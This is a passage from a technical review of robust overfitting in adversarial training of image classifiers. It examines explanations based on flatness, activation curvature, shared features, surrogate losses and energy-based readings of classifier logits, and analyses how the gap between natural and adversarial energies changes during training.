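These are all correlations. The loss might become sharper because the network is memorising its training images, in which case sharpness would be a symptom. Flatness doesn't guarantee robustness either. Among the methods that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares, early stopping gave the flattest minimum but not the highest robust test accuracy. The early-stopped network reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was small partly because it hadn't learned enough.

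Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the remedy in the same paper, applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the images:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in each layer l

where ρ is the average adversarial loss. Each training step first attacks the images with PGD, then shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss over the whole batch. The method computes the gradient at these shifted weights, uses it for the update, and then removes the shift. The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights, which avoids the scaling problem. AWP made the minimum flatter and increased robust accuracy when combined with several forms of adversarial training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but a network that must perform well with shifted weights probably also finds its training images harder to memorise. The benefit might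 come from that, with the flatness a by-product.

Weight averaging is also supposed to find flatter solutions. The table above includes it only in combination with distillation, so we can't credit the averaging for the combined method's small drop.

Some evidence suggests that the sharpness and label explanations describe the same process. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) uses softened labels during training but measures the loss with one-hot labels afterwards. The minimum was flatter than with SAT, although nothing in the method perturbs the weights. A plausible explanation is that confident labels make the network memorise hard images, and that this requires weights that can't change much without the loss rising. The experiment doesn't test that order of events.

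### Low-curvature activations

The activation functions that Singla and colleagues studied also reduce a kind of curvature, but it concerns how the output changes with the image, not with the weights. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the second derivative of the output is

∇²f(x) = W₁ᵀ diag(σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where σ'' is the second derivative of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An activation function that bends less sharply therefore makes the output bend less sharply as an attacker moves the image. Other things being equal, the attacker then needs a larger perturbation to change the prediction.

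The effect of replacing ReLU with SiLU depends on how much robust accuracy declines with ReLU. On CIFAR-100, the change raised final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 18.8% to 24.3%, while the best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 25.9% and 25.8%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell less with SiLU (from 49.4% to 48.9%) than with ReLU (from 51.1% to 49.2%), but SiLU still finished slightly lower because its best checkpoint was less robust.

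Singla and colleagues also trained networks with the activation function x · sigmoid(βx), whose curvature increases with β. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but final robust test accuracy rose from 45.2% to 50.6%. At β = 0.5 the network classified only 47.0% of its training images correctly under attack, so there was little room for a gap. Low curvature seems to prevent overfitting largely by limiting how well the network can fit anything, so these experiments are weak evidence that curvature itself causes the decline. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the curvature of the loss with respect to the image was one of the indicators that failed to predict the generalisation gap.

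### Losing the features that classes share

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline in robust accuracy to a change in the features the network uses. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a feature that detects wheels raises the logits of both classes. This helps early in training because it separates vehicles from animals. Later, much of the remaining loss on a car image may come from the probability the network still gives to "truck". Under a one-hot label, all of that probability counts as error, and the network can reduce it by relying less on wheels. It then has fewer ways to recognise a car when an attacker disturbs the features that only cars have.

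Wei and colleagues measured sharing by calculating how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to a class's logit, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They computed the cosine similarity between these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. The table shows this score and robust accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Checkpoint | Score, ε = 8/255 | Score, ε = 12/255 | Score, ε = 16/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy, ε = 12/255 | Accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
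|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Best | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Last | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

During each training run, the score and robust accuracy rise and fall together. But at each ε, the last network has a much lower score than the network at epoch 10 and is still more robust, so sharing alone can't determine robustness. Wei and colleagues saw the same late fall in sharing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer, which has a quite different design. With ε = 2/255 or with distillation, where there is little robust overfitting, the score hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

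They also analyse a simple model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier gives the classes' own features a weight w₁ and the shared ones a weight w₂. After an attack of size ε, the true class leads a given rival by

w₁a + w₂b − 2ε(w₁ + w₂)

where a is the value of the true class's own feature and b is the value of the feature it shares with the third class. The feature it shares with the rival raises both logits equally and cancels out.

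The training loss depends on the stronger rival, and therefore on the smaller of two shared features, whose average is μ − σ/√π. Increasing w₂ reduces the loss only if this average exceeds 2ε. For w₁, the condition is only that μ > 2ε. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, for example, training discards the shared features once ε exceeds about 0.36, but keeps the classes' own features until ε reaches 0.5. Discarding the shared features lowers accuracy, because two noisy signals together are more reliable than one. Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing raises the value of ε at which the shared features disappear, so their explanation fits well with the one based on labels.

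The model explains why a robust loss might penalise useful features, but it does not include a finite training set or a late stage of training. Its classifier would lose accuracy on training and test images equally, whereas robust overfitting leaves the training images well classified. Wei and colleagues suggest that the network also memorises individual images, which would explain the difference but relies on Dong and colleagues' account. They did not test a method that only preserves shared features. Distillation preserves them and prevents the decline, but it also softens the labels. So far, the loss of shared features has been shown to accompany the decline, and there is a reasonable mechanism by which it could cause it, but causation has not been shown.

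### Is there too little data?

A network with many more training images would have less to gain from memorising the peculiarities of each one. Earlier theoretical work found that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple cases. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result about fitting noisy labels too closely. They use squared error instead of cross-entropy and write σ² for the part of the label's variance that the image can't predict. If a function has an average squared error of R on its unattacked training examples, then

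robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

Here ρ is the size of the permitted perturbation and L limits how quickly the function's output can change with its input. If σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.04 − 0.15² = 0.0175, so robust test error must exceed robust training error by at least that much. This happens because no function can have an expected test error below σ², while a smooth function that fits the training labels more closely than that will also have a low error on the attacked training images.

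The bound makes precise the idea that fitting noisy labels creates a robust generalisation gap. It doesn't show that test error rises during training, since a gap can also open when training error falls and test error stays the same. The bound is also uninformative once Lρ is large. In the example, it reaches zero at Lρ = 0.1.

The extra images in Rice and colleagues' study raised robust accuracy, but the results were too noisy to show how much of the decline the images had prevented. Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps, can supply far more images, limited only by the available computing power. Wei and colleagues note that using generated images requires considerably more data and computing time, and suggest choosing them according to the features that classes share.

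The benefit of more data is hard to separate from that of a larger network. The more robust of Lee and Chung's two teachers is a 70-layer Wide ResNet whose published name refers to 100 million diffusion-generated images. The other has 34 layers and a different training method, so we can't tell how much of the 8.4-point difference in their AutoAttack accuracy comes from the generated images. Network size clearly matters when the data stay the same, since the number of unlearnable images was 70% lower for the 34-layer Wide ResNet than for the ResNet-18. A small network's apparent shortage of data may therefore partly be a shortage of capacity.

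### Is the attacker maximising the wrong loss?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) traces the problem to the loss function. Robustness depends on whether the classifier is wrong, but this classification error jumps between zero and one, so it provides no useful gradient. Researchers therefore use a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. A suitably scaled surrogate is never smaller than the classification error, so a defender who makes the surrogate small also makes the error small. An attacker who makes the surrogate large has no such guarantee, because raising an upper limit on the error needn't raise the error itself.

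Their example compares two perturbations of an input in a ten-class problem. The first leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the others with 0.10 each. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. Only the second causes a misclassification, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore return the first and miss the adversarial example.

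Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective from the defender, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong class j, their Best Targeted Attack (BETA) maximises the margin z_j − z_y, the amount by which that class's logit exceeds the true class's. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the exact maximum is positive, the perturbation causes a misclassification; otherwise, no adversarial example exists within the bound. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the images BETA produces. BETA needs a separate search for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

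Training with BETA gave robustness comparable to that of standard algorithms on CIFAR-10, and Robey and colleagues report no robust overfitting. They conclude that the decline comes from using the wrong surrogate and that a correct formulation is enough to remove it. This is a fairly direct test of their explanation, because it changes the attack but keeps the defender's loss and the one-hot labels. However, the new attack also changes which images the network trains on, and these may be harder to memorise.

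Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on training images. If cross-entropy attacks were too weak to train against, the final network should fail on its own training images under a stronger attack, as it does after catastrophic overfitting. But Rice and colleagues found that the network stays robust on its training images and fails mainly on new ones. The softened-label methods also count against the stronger claim, because they removed most of the decline without a margin-based attack. If both sets of results hold, neither one-hot labels nor a surrogate-based attack produces the decline without the other.

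## How can a classifier be read as an energy-based model?

Mirza and colleagues explain robust overfitting by a growing gap between the energies of natural and adversarial images. We can compute these energies from the logits of an ordinary classifier without retraining it. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same logits define a probability distribution over images as well as over classes. But training a network to classify does not fully determine the distribution over images, so we need to know what we can infer from an energy value before using it as an explanation.

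### From energy to probability

An energy-based model assigns each image x a number E(x), its energy, and converts it into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The lower an image's energy, the more likely it is under the model. An image with an energy 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can't compute Z for a deep network because there are far too many possible images, but Z is the same for every image, so it cancels in the ratio of two images' probabilities.

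Grathwohl and colleagues apply this to a classifier by treating each logit as a statement about an image and a class together:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z, so the joint energy is E(x, y) = −z_y

Adding up p(x, y) over all the classes gives the probability of the image alone:

p(x) = [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)] / Z, so the marginal energy is E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax probability of class y. The classifier's predictions are therefore exactly what they were before. Cross-entropy also takes a simple form:

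CE(x, y) = −z_y + log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)] = E(x, y) − E(x)

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −3 for truck. Their exponentials add up to 10.16, so E(x) = −log 10.16 = −2.32. This value doesn't depend on the label, but the joint energy and the loss do.

| True class | Logit | E(x, y) | Cross-entropy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −2 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
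| Dog | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| Truck | −3 | 3 | 5.32 | 0.005 |

### Why the loss doesn't fix the energy

Adding 5 to all three logits lowers E(x) to −7.32 and every joint energy by 5, but the probabilities and the loss stay the same. If the network added 5 for every image, exp(−E(x)) and Z would both grow by a factor of e⁵, so the density wouldn't change either. But the shift can vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the loss on every image unchanged. The marginal energy then becomes E(x) − g(x), so two networks with identical predictions can define completely different densities over images. They can also have different energy gaps, because ΔE(x) changes by g(x*) − g(x).

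A real network could easily contain such a shift. Its last layer computes z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k, where h(x) is a vector of features, w_k is the vector for class k and b_k is a constant. Adding the same vector c to every class vector adds c · h(x) to every logit. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) numerically tested 100 random changes of this general kind, and no output probability moved by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The cross-entropy loss also has zero curvature in the direction of a common shift, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows, so minimizing it does not favor one shift over another.

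Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to train the network as a model of images too. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classification. For the second, they sample from the model by starting at random images and repeatedly moving towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. The training update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary Wide ResNet, so one set of logits can serve both purposes reasonably well. But p(x) was still a mediocre guide to whether an image came from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random SVHN one, was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on p(x), so there is less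 reason to think its energies describe how common an image is.

Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that ordinary training nevertheless brings the implied density close to the true one by accident. This would explain why the gradients of the logits with respect to the image often show recognisable structure, even though they could be arbitrary. In their experiments, adding a penalty that aligns the two densities made the gradients more structured, and reducing the alignment made them less structured. These results support a link between alignment and structure, but they don't establish that ordinary training produces the alignment.

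### What fixes it in practice

Ordinary training does restrict the common shift, for a reason unrelated to the density of images. The argument is derived here from the definitions above and is not a published result.

*The Z-loss* (2016) notes that the derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, p_k − t_k, sum to zero. This is because the predicted and target probabilities each sum to one. The gradient for class vector w_k is (p_k − t_k)h(x), so the updates to the class vectors also sum to zero, and gradient descent on cross-entropy never changes w_1 + … + w_K. The same is true of the TRADES loss, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

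Only weight decay changes the sum, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Mirza and colleagues train with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a maximum learning rate of 0.1. At that learning rate, the sum shrinks by about 0.05% per step. With batches of 128 images, that amounts to about 18% in one epoch of CIFAR-10 and 86% in ten. The sum also starts fairly small, because the class vectors are initially random and partly cancel. If weight decay also applies to the constants b_k, their sum shrinks in the same way. The average logit should therefore end up close to zero for every image, natural or adversarial.

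Once the average logit is zero, the energy has a simple meaning. Averaging the identity CE(x, k) = E(x, k) − E(x) over all K classes removes the joint energies and leaves

E(x) = [log p_1(x) + … + log p_K(x)] / K

The logits in the cat example add up to zero, so we can check this against the table. The average of the log-probabilities −0.32, −1.32 and −5.32 is −2.32, which is the marginal energy. When a network's logits always add up to zero, the predicted probabilities completely determine the marginal energy, so it contains no separate information about how common the image is, and the energy gap only compares two sets of predictions.

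The average of the log probabilities is highest when all the classes are equally likely, so E(x) can't exceed −log K. This limit is −2.30 for ten classes, −4.61 for 100 and −5.30 for 200. A more confident prediction forces the energy lower. If the largest probability is p, the highest possible energy is

log p − [(K − 1)/K] · log[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)]

For ten classes, this gives:

| Largest probability | Highest possible E(x) |
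|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | −2.67 |
| 0.9 | −4.06 |
| 0.99 | −6.12 |
| 0.999 | −8.19 |

Low energy is a sign that the network is confident in one class, but not proof of it. With two logits of 8 and eight of −2, the energy is −8.69, but the network splits nearly all the probability evenly between two classes. Because E(x) is an average of log probabilities, one extremely improbable class is enough to make it low. Nine logits of 7 and one of −63 give an energy of −9.20, although nine of the ten classes are equally likely.

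The derivation assumes gradient descent with the same learning rate for all the weights in the last layer. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately, can change the sum of the class vectors. A loss that penalises the energy can also change this sum, because adding the same amount to every logit then changes the loss.

Mirza and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the limit. They plotted energies for CIFAR-10 training images during SAT, and after one epoch the scale for E(x) runs from about −4 to −2. At the end of training, they binned the images by energy, from −2 down to −18. They describe the energies as starting around zero. That fits the joint energy, but ten logits of zero give a marginal energy of −2.30. The plots are too coarse to distinguish a limit of −2.30 from one of −2. Recording the average logit for each image would be a much better test.

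Their figures also show that the network misclassifies images with higher energies more often. The average energy was −7.80 for training images that a robust network classified correctly and −4.34 for those it got wrong. Of the 9,224 images with energies above −3.87, the network misclassified 2,724, or 30%. It misclassified none of the 6,500 images with the lowest energies and 2% of the rest. By the formula above, the network can't give any class a probability of more than about 0.88 when an image's energy is above −3.87, so we'd expect frequent mistakes in this group.

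### How attacks move the energy

An untargeted attack is designed to raise the cross-entropy, E(x*, y) − E(x*). It can do this by raising the joint energy of the true class, lowering the marginal energy, or both. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that untargeted adversarial images had lower marginal energies than natural ones, and that stronger attacks lowered the energy further. This surprised them because researchers often assume that adversarial images lie away from the natural data, whereas the density implied by the classifier makes these images more likely than natural ones.

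Mirza and colleagues tested many attacks on a Wide ResNet that had not been adversarially trained and that classified 94.8% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, lowered E(x) sharply and raised E(x, y). The average E(x) fell as they increased the number of steps to 50, although accuracy was close to zero after far fewer steps. On CIFAR-100, PGD lowered the average energy of three smaller networks to about −50.

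Three sets of logits for a cat photograph illustrate why the energy falls so far.

| Stage of the attack | Cat | Dog | Truck | E(x) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 8 | −1 | −7 | −8.0 | 0.0001 |
| At the boundary | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2.7 | 0.7 |
| After many steps | −9 | 20 | −11 | −20.0 | 29 |

The energy first rises as the network's confidence in "cat" drops, then falls as its confidence in "dog" grows. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so PGD keeps raising the dog logit long after the prediction has changed.

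This may also explain an exception in later work. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on non-robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that one-step FGSM raised E(x), although it uses the same loss as PGD. They suggest that a single step is too coarse an approximation. In the example's terms, one step may weaken the true class without making another class dominant, which would leave the image near the middle row.

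A targeted attack tries to make the network predict a chosen class t, usually by minimising E(x*, t) − E(x*). Raising the marginal energy E(x*) reduces this loss, whereas an untargeted attack benefits from lowering it. The targeted loss also cannot fall below zero. Once the target class has a probability close to one, the gradient almost disappears, and increasing the class's logit further barely reduces the loss.

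The table summarises the shifts in both papers. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to the input that closes the gap between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

| Attack | What it changes | Shift in E(x) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and APGD-CE | Cross-entropy, many steps | Down |
| The TRADES attack | Divergence from the natural prediction | Down |
| FGSM | Cross-entropy, one step | Up |
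| Targeted Auto-PGD | Prediction of a chosen class | Up |
| FAB | Distance to the decision boundary | Up |
| Carlini–Wagner and APGD-DLR | Gap between logits | Little, or slightly up |
| Square Attack | Random changes, no gradients | Little |

The sign argument applies only loosely to targeted Auto-PGD, which in AutoAttack normally uses the difference of logits ratio instead of cross-entropy. That ratio doesn't contain E(x) as a separate term. The TRADES attack was much weaker than PGD on this network and left about 30% of the images correctly classified. For some images it raised the true class's logit, which is possible because the attack doesn't use the label.

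Mirza and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall in E(x) under PGD as a loss of overall confidence, but if the average logit is near zero, it usually means the network has become very confident in a wrong class. An attack can also succeed without this fall. Beadini and Masi built a version of PGD that fools the classifier while keeping the energy similar to that of natural data. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tests an attack that only raises E(x, y) and ignores E(x). It reduced a non-robust network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack on cross-entropy. Low E(x) is therefore a side effect of maximising cross-entropy for many steps, and poor evidence that adversarial images resemble natural ones.

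### Two ways to shape the energy near the data

Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that adversarial training resembles the training of an energy-based model, since both use gradients to create new images and then adjust the network to reduce its response to them. Zhu and colleagues point out that energy-based training starts from noise, finds images with low energy and raises their energy, while adversarial training starts from a real image, finds a nearby image with high joint energy and lowers that energy. In their account, both methods leave the energy low and fairly flat around real images, which makes it harder for a small perturbation to change the true class's logit.

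Zhu and colleagues tracked these changes over 50 epochs of SAT on CIFAR-10. The attack raised E(x, y) throughout training, and the update to the network then lowered it. The effect of the updates on E(x) fluctuated around zero, and they conclude that classification doesn't optimise the marginal energy well.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a training step could move the logits of one image directly down the gradient of the loss, by a small amount η. The joint energy would change by −η(1 − p_y), which is always a decrease. The marginal energy would change by

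−η(p_y − p_1² − … − p_K²)

The change in E(x) is zero or negative when the true class has the largest probability, but it can be positive otherwise. With two classes, for example, E(x) rises by 0.48η when p_y = 0.2 and falls by 0.08η when p_y = 0.9. A batch of attacked images contains both kinds, so their effects can partly cancel. The calculation also leaves out the effect of a real update on the logits of other images.

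Zhu and colleagues also plotted the joint energy around one CIFAR-10 image along two random directions. The energy surface around the image was sharp in an ordinary network and smoother and lower in an adversarially trained one. Even in the adversarially trained network, the lowest point was away from the image. The plot illustrates the idea, but it covers too little to show how common the pattern is.

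Adversarially trained classifiers can also generate images, which suggests that their energies contain information about the data. The usual method starts from noise and repeatedly changes it so that the classifier favours a chosen class. Zhu and colleagues obtained better images by lowering E(x, y) alone than by lowering cross-entropy, which also includes E(x). In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 85 for a robust classifier, 48 for an improved version of JEM and 41 for the same model with adversarial training. Some of the information comes from the starting image. With one robust network, Mirza and colleagues obtained a distance of 357 when they started from random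 noise and 97 when they started from images built from the main patterns in each class's real photographs.

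## How does the gap between natural and adversarial energy change during training?

Mirza and colleagues base their explanation of robust overfitting on the energy gap between natural and attacked training images, which they measured at every epoch. The gap is ΔE(x) = E(x) − E(x*), the marginal energy of the natural image x minus that of its attacked version x*. With SAT, the average gap starts close to zero, then falls well below zero at about the time the error on attacked test images starts to rise.

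### The gap in SAT and TRADES

Their 2024 paper divides a 100-epoch SAT run into three phases. Natural and attacked images have similar energies during the first two, so the gap does not distinguish those phases. In the third, ΔE(x) falls steeply while robust test error rises. Judging by the plot's scale, the average gap ends near −0.6. The 2025 paper, which Mirza and colleagues list as a technical report, describes only two phases and shows the same fall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

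With TRADES, the gap stays almost constant near zero, and the error on attacked test images keeps decreasing. In a separate plot of the TRADES gap for CIFAR-100, the scale runs only from about −0.04 to 0.02. Mirza and colleagues conclude that keeping natural and adversarial energies similar is essential for reducing robust overfitting.

The decline in robust accuracy was fairly mild in the 2025 paper's main experiments. ResNet-18 networks trained with SAT for 100 epochs lost 2.0 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD between the best checkpoint and the last on CIFAR-10, and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack they lost 0.9 and 0.2 points. All four figures are averages over three random seeds. Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch run, by comparison, lost 8.2 points under PGD. If the plotted runs used the same settings as the main experiments, the energy gap can fall clearly while robustness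 declines only a little.

The contrast with TRADES is also less informative than it looks. Test error didn't rise in the plotted TRADES run, so the run can't show what happens to the gap when TRADES overfits. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES can overfit when training lasts for 200 epochs. A gap that stayed near zero throughout a run that overfit would be strong evidence against the energy explanation, and a growing gap would support it. The two methods also use different training attacks. Each curve appears to compare natural images with the attacked images from that method's own training, so part of the difference between the curves could come from the attacks and not the networks.

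The spread of the gap matters as well as its mean. If half the images had a gap of +2 and the other half −2, the mean would be zero even though the attack changed every image's energy by 2.

### Why is the gap negative?

A negative gap means that the attacked image has higher energy than the natural one. On an ordinary, non-robust network, PGD usually makes the attacked image's energy much lower instead. The 2024 paper's abstract states that untargeted attacks create images with lower energy than the originals, which describes non-robust networks but not the last phase of SAT.

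The sign of the gap depends on how confident the attack makes the network in a wrong class. In the cat example from the previous section, the energy rose as the attack approached the decision boundary and fell only once the network had become confident in "dog". Late in SAT, most attacks on training images fail to cross the boundary. They make the network less confident in the true class without making it confident in another, so the adversarial image has higher energy than the natural one. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that an overfitted network remains robust on its training images.

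We can make this precise by defining a gap for the joint energy too, ΔE(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x*, y). Since cross-entropy is the joint energy minus the marginal energy, the attack changes the loss by

loss(x*) − loss(x) = [E(x*, y) − E(x*)] − [E(x, y) − E(x)] = ΔE(x) − ΔE(x, y)

The loss therefore depends on the difference between the two gaps, not on the size of either. The table gives three invented examples for a network with ten classes. Logits not shown are zero, and each arrow goes from the value for the natural image to the value for the attacked one.

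| Case | True-class logit | Loss | ΔE(x) | ΔE(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, late in SAT | 12 → 8 | 0.00006 → 0.003 | −4.0 | −4 |
| PGD, ordinary network | 12 → −5, with a rival class at 20 | 0.00006 → 25 | +8.0 | −17 |
| FGSM, after catastrophic overfitting | 4 → 9 | 0.15 → 0.001 | +4.8 | +5 |

The marginal gap is positive in the last two cases for opposite reasons. PGD fools the ordinary network completely, while the one-step attack in the last row makes the image easier to classify. We therefore can't tell from a positive ΔE(x) alone whether an attack has succeeded. The joint gap can help, because it is negative when the attack lowers the true class's logit and positive when the attack raises it.

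### Which images carry the gap?

At the end of SAT, the images with the lowest energies have the most negative gaps. Mirza and colleagues grouped the training images by E(x), in bins from [−4, −2] down to [−18, −16], and plotted the spread of ΔE(x) in each bin. The scale runs from −4 to 3, so the gap for a single image can be several times the average. The network classifies most low-energy images correctly and confidently, and attacks on them are weak, with losses close to zero, so the attack changes the energy most on the images where it damages the prediction least.

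After one epoch of SAT, most attacked training images have a high loss. By epoch 50, the loss is near zero for most of them, and only high-energy images still produce strong adversarial examples. At epoch 100, the loss is still near zero for most images. The energies continue to fall even for images the network has already fitted, because with one-hot labels a higher logit for the true class always lowers the loss a little.

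A large gap can coexist with two tiny losses because, by the identity above, losses near zero only require ΔE(x) and ΔE(x, y) to be almost equal, and both can still be large. In the table's first row, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99994 on the natural image and 0.997 on the attacked one, yet the energies differ by 4. If we subtract the average logit from every class, as the weight decay argument in the previous section suggests, the gap is still −3.6, so it isn't just a result of setting the other logits to zero.

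For images that the network fits this well, the gap is closely related to the ratio of the two losses. If the average logit is zero and all the wrong classes are equally likely, then with ten classes

ΔE(x) ≈ 0.9 · log[loss(x) / loss(x*)]

This approximation follows from the definitions and does not come from either paper. In the example, the loss on the attacked image is about 55 times the loss on the natural one, which gives a gap of −3.6. But the loss increases by only 0.003, which would be too small to see on an ordinary plot of training loss. If every training image were fitted this closely, the average gap of −0.6 in SAT would mean that the loss was typically about twice as high on attacked images as on natural ones.

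Growth in the logits alone can also widen the gap. Suppose an attack always removes a third of the true class's logit. If training raises that logit from 6 to 12 on the natural image, the attacked image's logit rises from 4 to 8. The gap widens from −1.9 to −4.0, although the network has become more confident about both images and the attack still fails. A wider gap on training images therefore doesn't necessarily mean those images are closer to being misclassified.

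Mirza and colleagues (2025) also compared the gap with the probabilistic margin, the difference between the predicted probability of the true class and that of its strongest rival. The images with negative gaps were the low-energy ones with extreme margins, apparently those the network classified correctly with the most confidence. (The paper calls these margins negative, so it apparently subtracts the true class's probability from the rival's.) This pattern fits the formula, since the two losses can differ by a large factor only if at least one of them is very small or the attack has greatly increased the loss.

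### The gap rises in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting changes the gap in the opposite direction. Mirza and colleagues trained networks for 50 epochs with RS-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from a random point within the bound. Natural and attacked images again had similar energies early in training. When catastrophic overfitting began, the average gap rose sharply because the energies of most natural images became much higher than those of their attacked versions. By the end, the CIFAR-10 network classified 89.5% of natural test images correctly but none under 20-step PGD. The CIFAR-100 network also classified none correctly under PGD.

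Much of the rise comes from abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked images with a lower loss than the originals (the table's last row shows one). Their number surged at the collapse, and almost all had lower energies than the natural images they came from.

The number of abnormal examples doesn't seem to determine whether a network collapses, however. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, although until the point of collapse their number was almost the same with and without the penalty. The bigger difference was in which images produced them. Early in training, abnormal examples came from images with low energy and low loss, but just before the collapse, they began to come from images with higher energy and loss. In SAT, where the collapse doesn't normally happen, they always had low energy.

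Even high-energy abnormal examples don't always lead to a collapse. TRADES produced many and remained robust. When Mirza and colleagues attacked the same TRADES networks using cross-entropy, the abnormal examples had low energy and low loss, so their energy and loss depend on the attack as well as the network. They conclude that abnormal examples are a by-product of distorted decision boundaries, not the cause of the collapse. The same doubt applies to the energy gap, which is also calculated from attacked images and can change with the attack.

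The gap between natural and adversarial energies thus grows in both kinds of overfitting, but they have little else in common. In SAT, the network is more confident about the natural image, as expected after an attack, whereas in collapsed single-step training it is more confident about the attacked image, because the attack no longer works as intended. A penalty on the size of the gap, such as the Delta Energy Regularizer, can be applied to both, but its success wouldn't show that they have the same cause.

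### Do more robust models have smaller gaps?

Mirza and colleagues also measured the gap on test images for eight published CIFAR-10 models, listed in the table by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. MART and GAIR-RST weight some training examples more than others, IKL modifies the divergence used in TRADES, and Better DM trains with TRADES on images from a diffusion model.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
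|---|---|---|
| SAT | 49.3% | None |
| TRADES | 53.1% | None |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.2% | None |
| MART | 56.3% | Real |
| IKL | 57.1% | None |
| GAIR-RST | 59.6% | Real |
| IKL with generated images | 67.7% | Generated |
| Better DM | 70.7% | Generated |

The distribution of ΔE(x) tends to move towards zero and narrow as robust accuracy increases. The 2024 paper at one point describes this as a decrease in E(x) − E(x*), but this must refer to the size of the gap, because a negative gap moves away from zero as it decreases.

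This is a correlation across only eight models that differ in several other ways. The three most robust all trained on extra images. The two IKL models differ by 10.6 points, and generated images probably account for much of that difference, so the extra data could have both raised robustness and narrowed the gap without one causing the other. The models also come from different research groups and don't all use the same architecture, and larger networks are often more robust.

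The training loss is a more direct confounder. At least five of the eight models (TRADES, MART, both IKL models and Better DM) were trained with a penalty on the divergence between natural and adversarial predictions. This penalty also tends to bring the energies together. The comparison with SAT is therefore partly between methods that discourage an energy gap and one that doesn't.

ΔE(x) is also difficult to compare between networks because it has no fixed scale. Halving every logit in a network shrinks its gaps without changing its robustness. A less confident network would therefore seem to have a smoother energy than a more confident one with the same decision boundaries. Dividing each gap by the typical size of that network's logits would make the comparison fairer.

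The 2025 paper also includes a clear exception to the pattern, in which a small gap accompanied lower robustness under a stricter test. MAIL-AT is a version of SAT that gives very little weight to images the network already classifies confidently. Its gap was close to zero, and its robust accuracy barely declined during training. On CIFAR-10, its final robust accuracy was higher than SAT's under PGD (53.0% versus 47.1%) but lower under AutoAttack, the stricter test (42.9% versus 44.5%).

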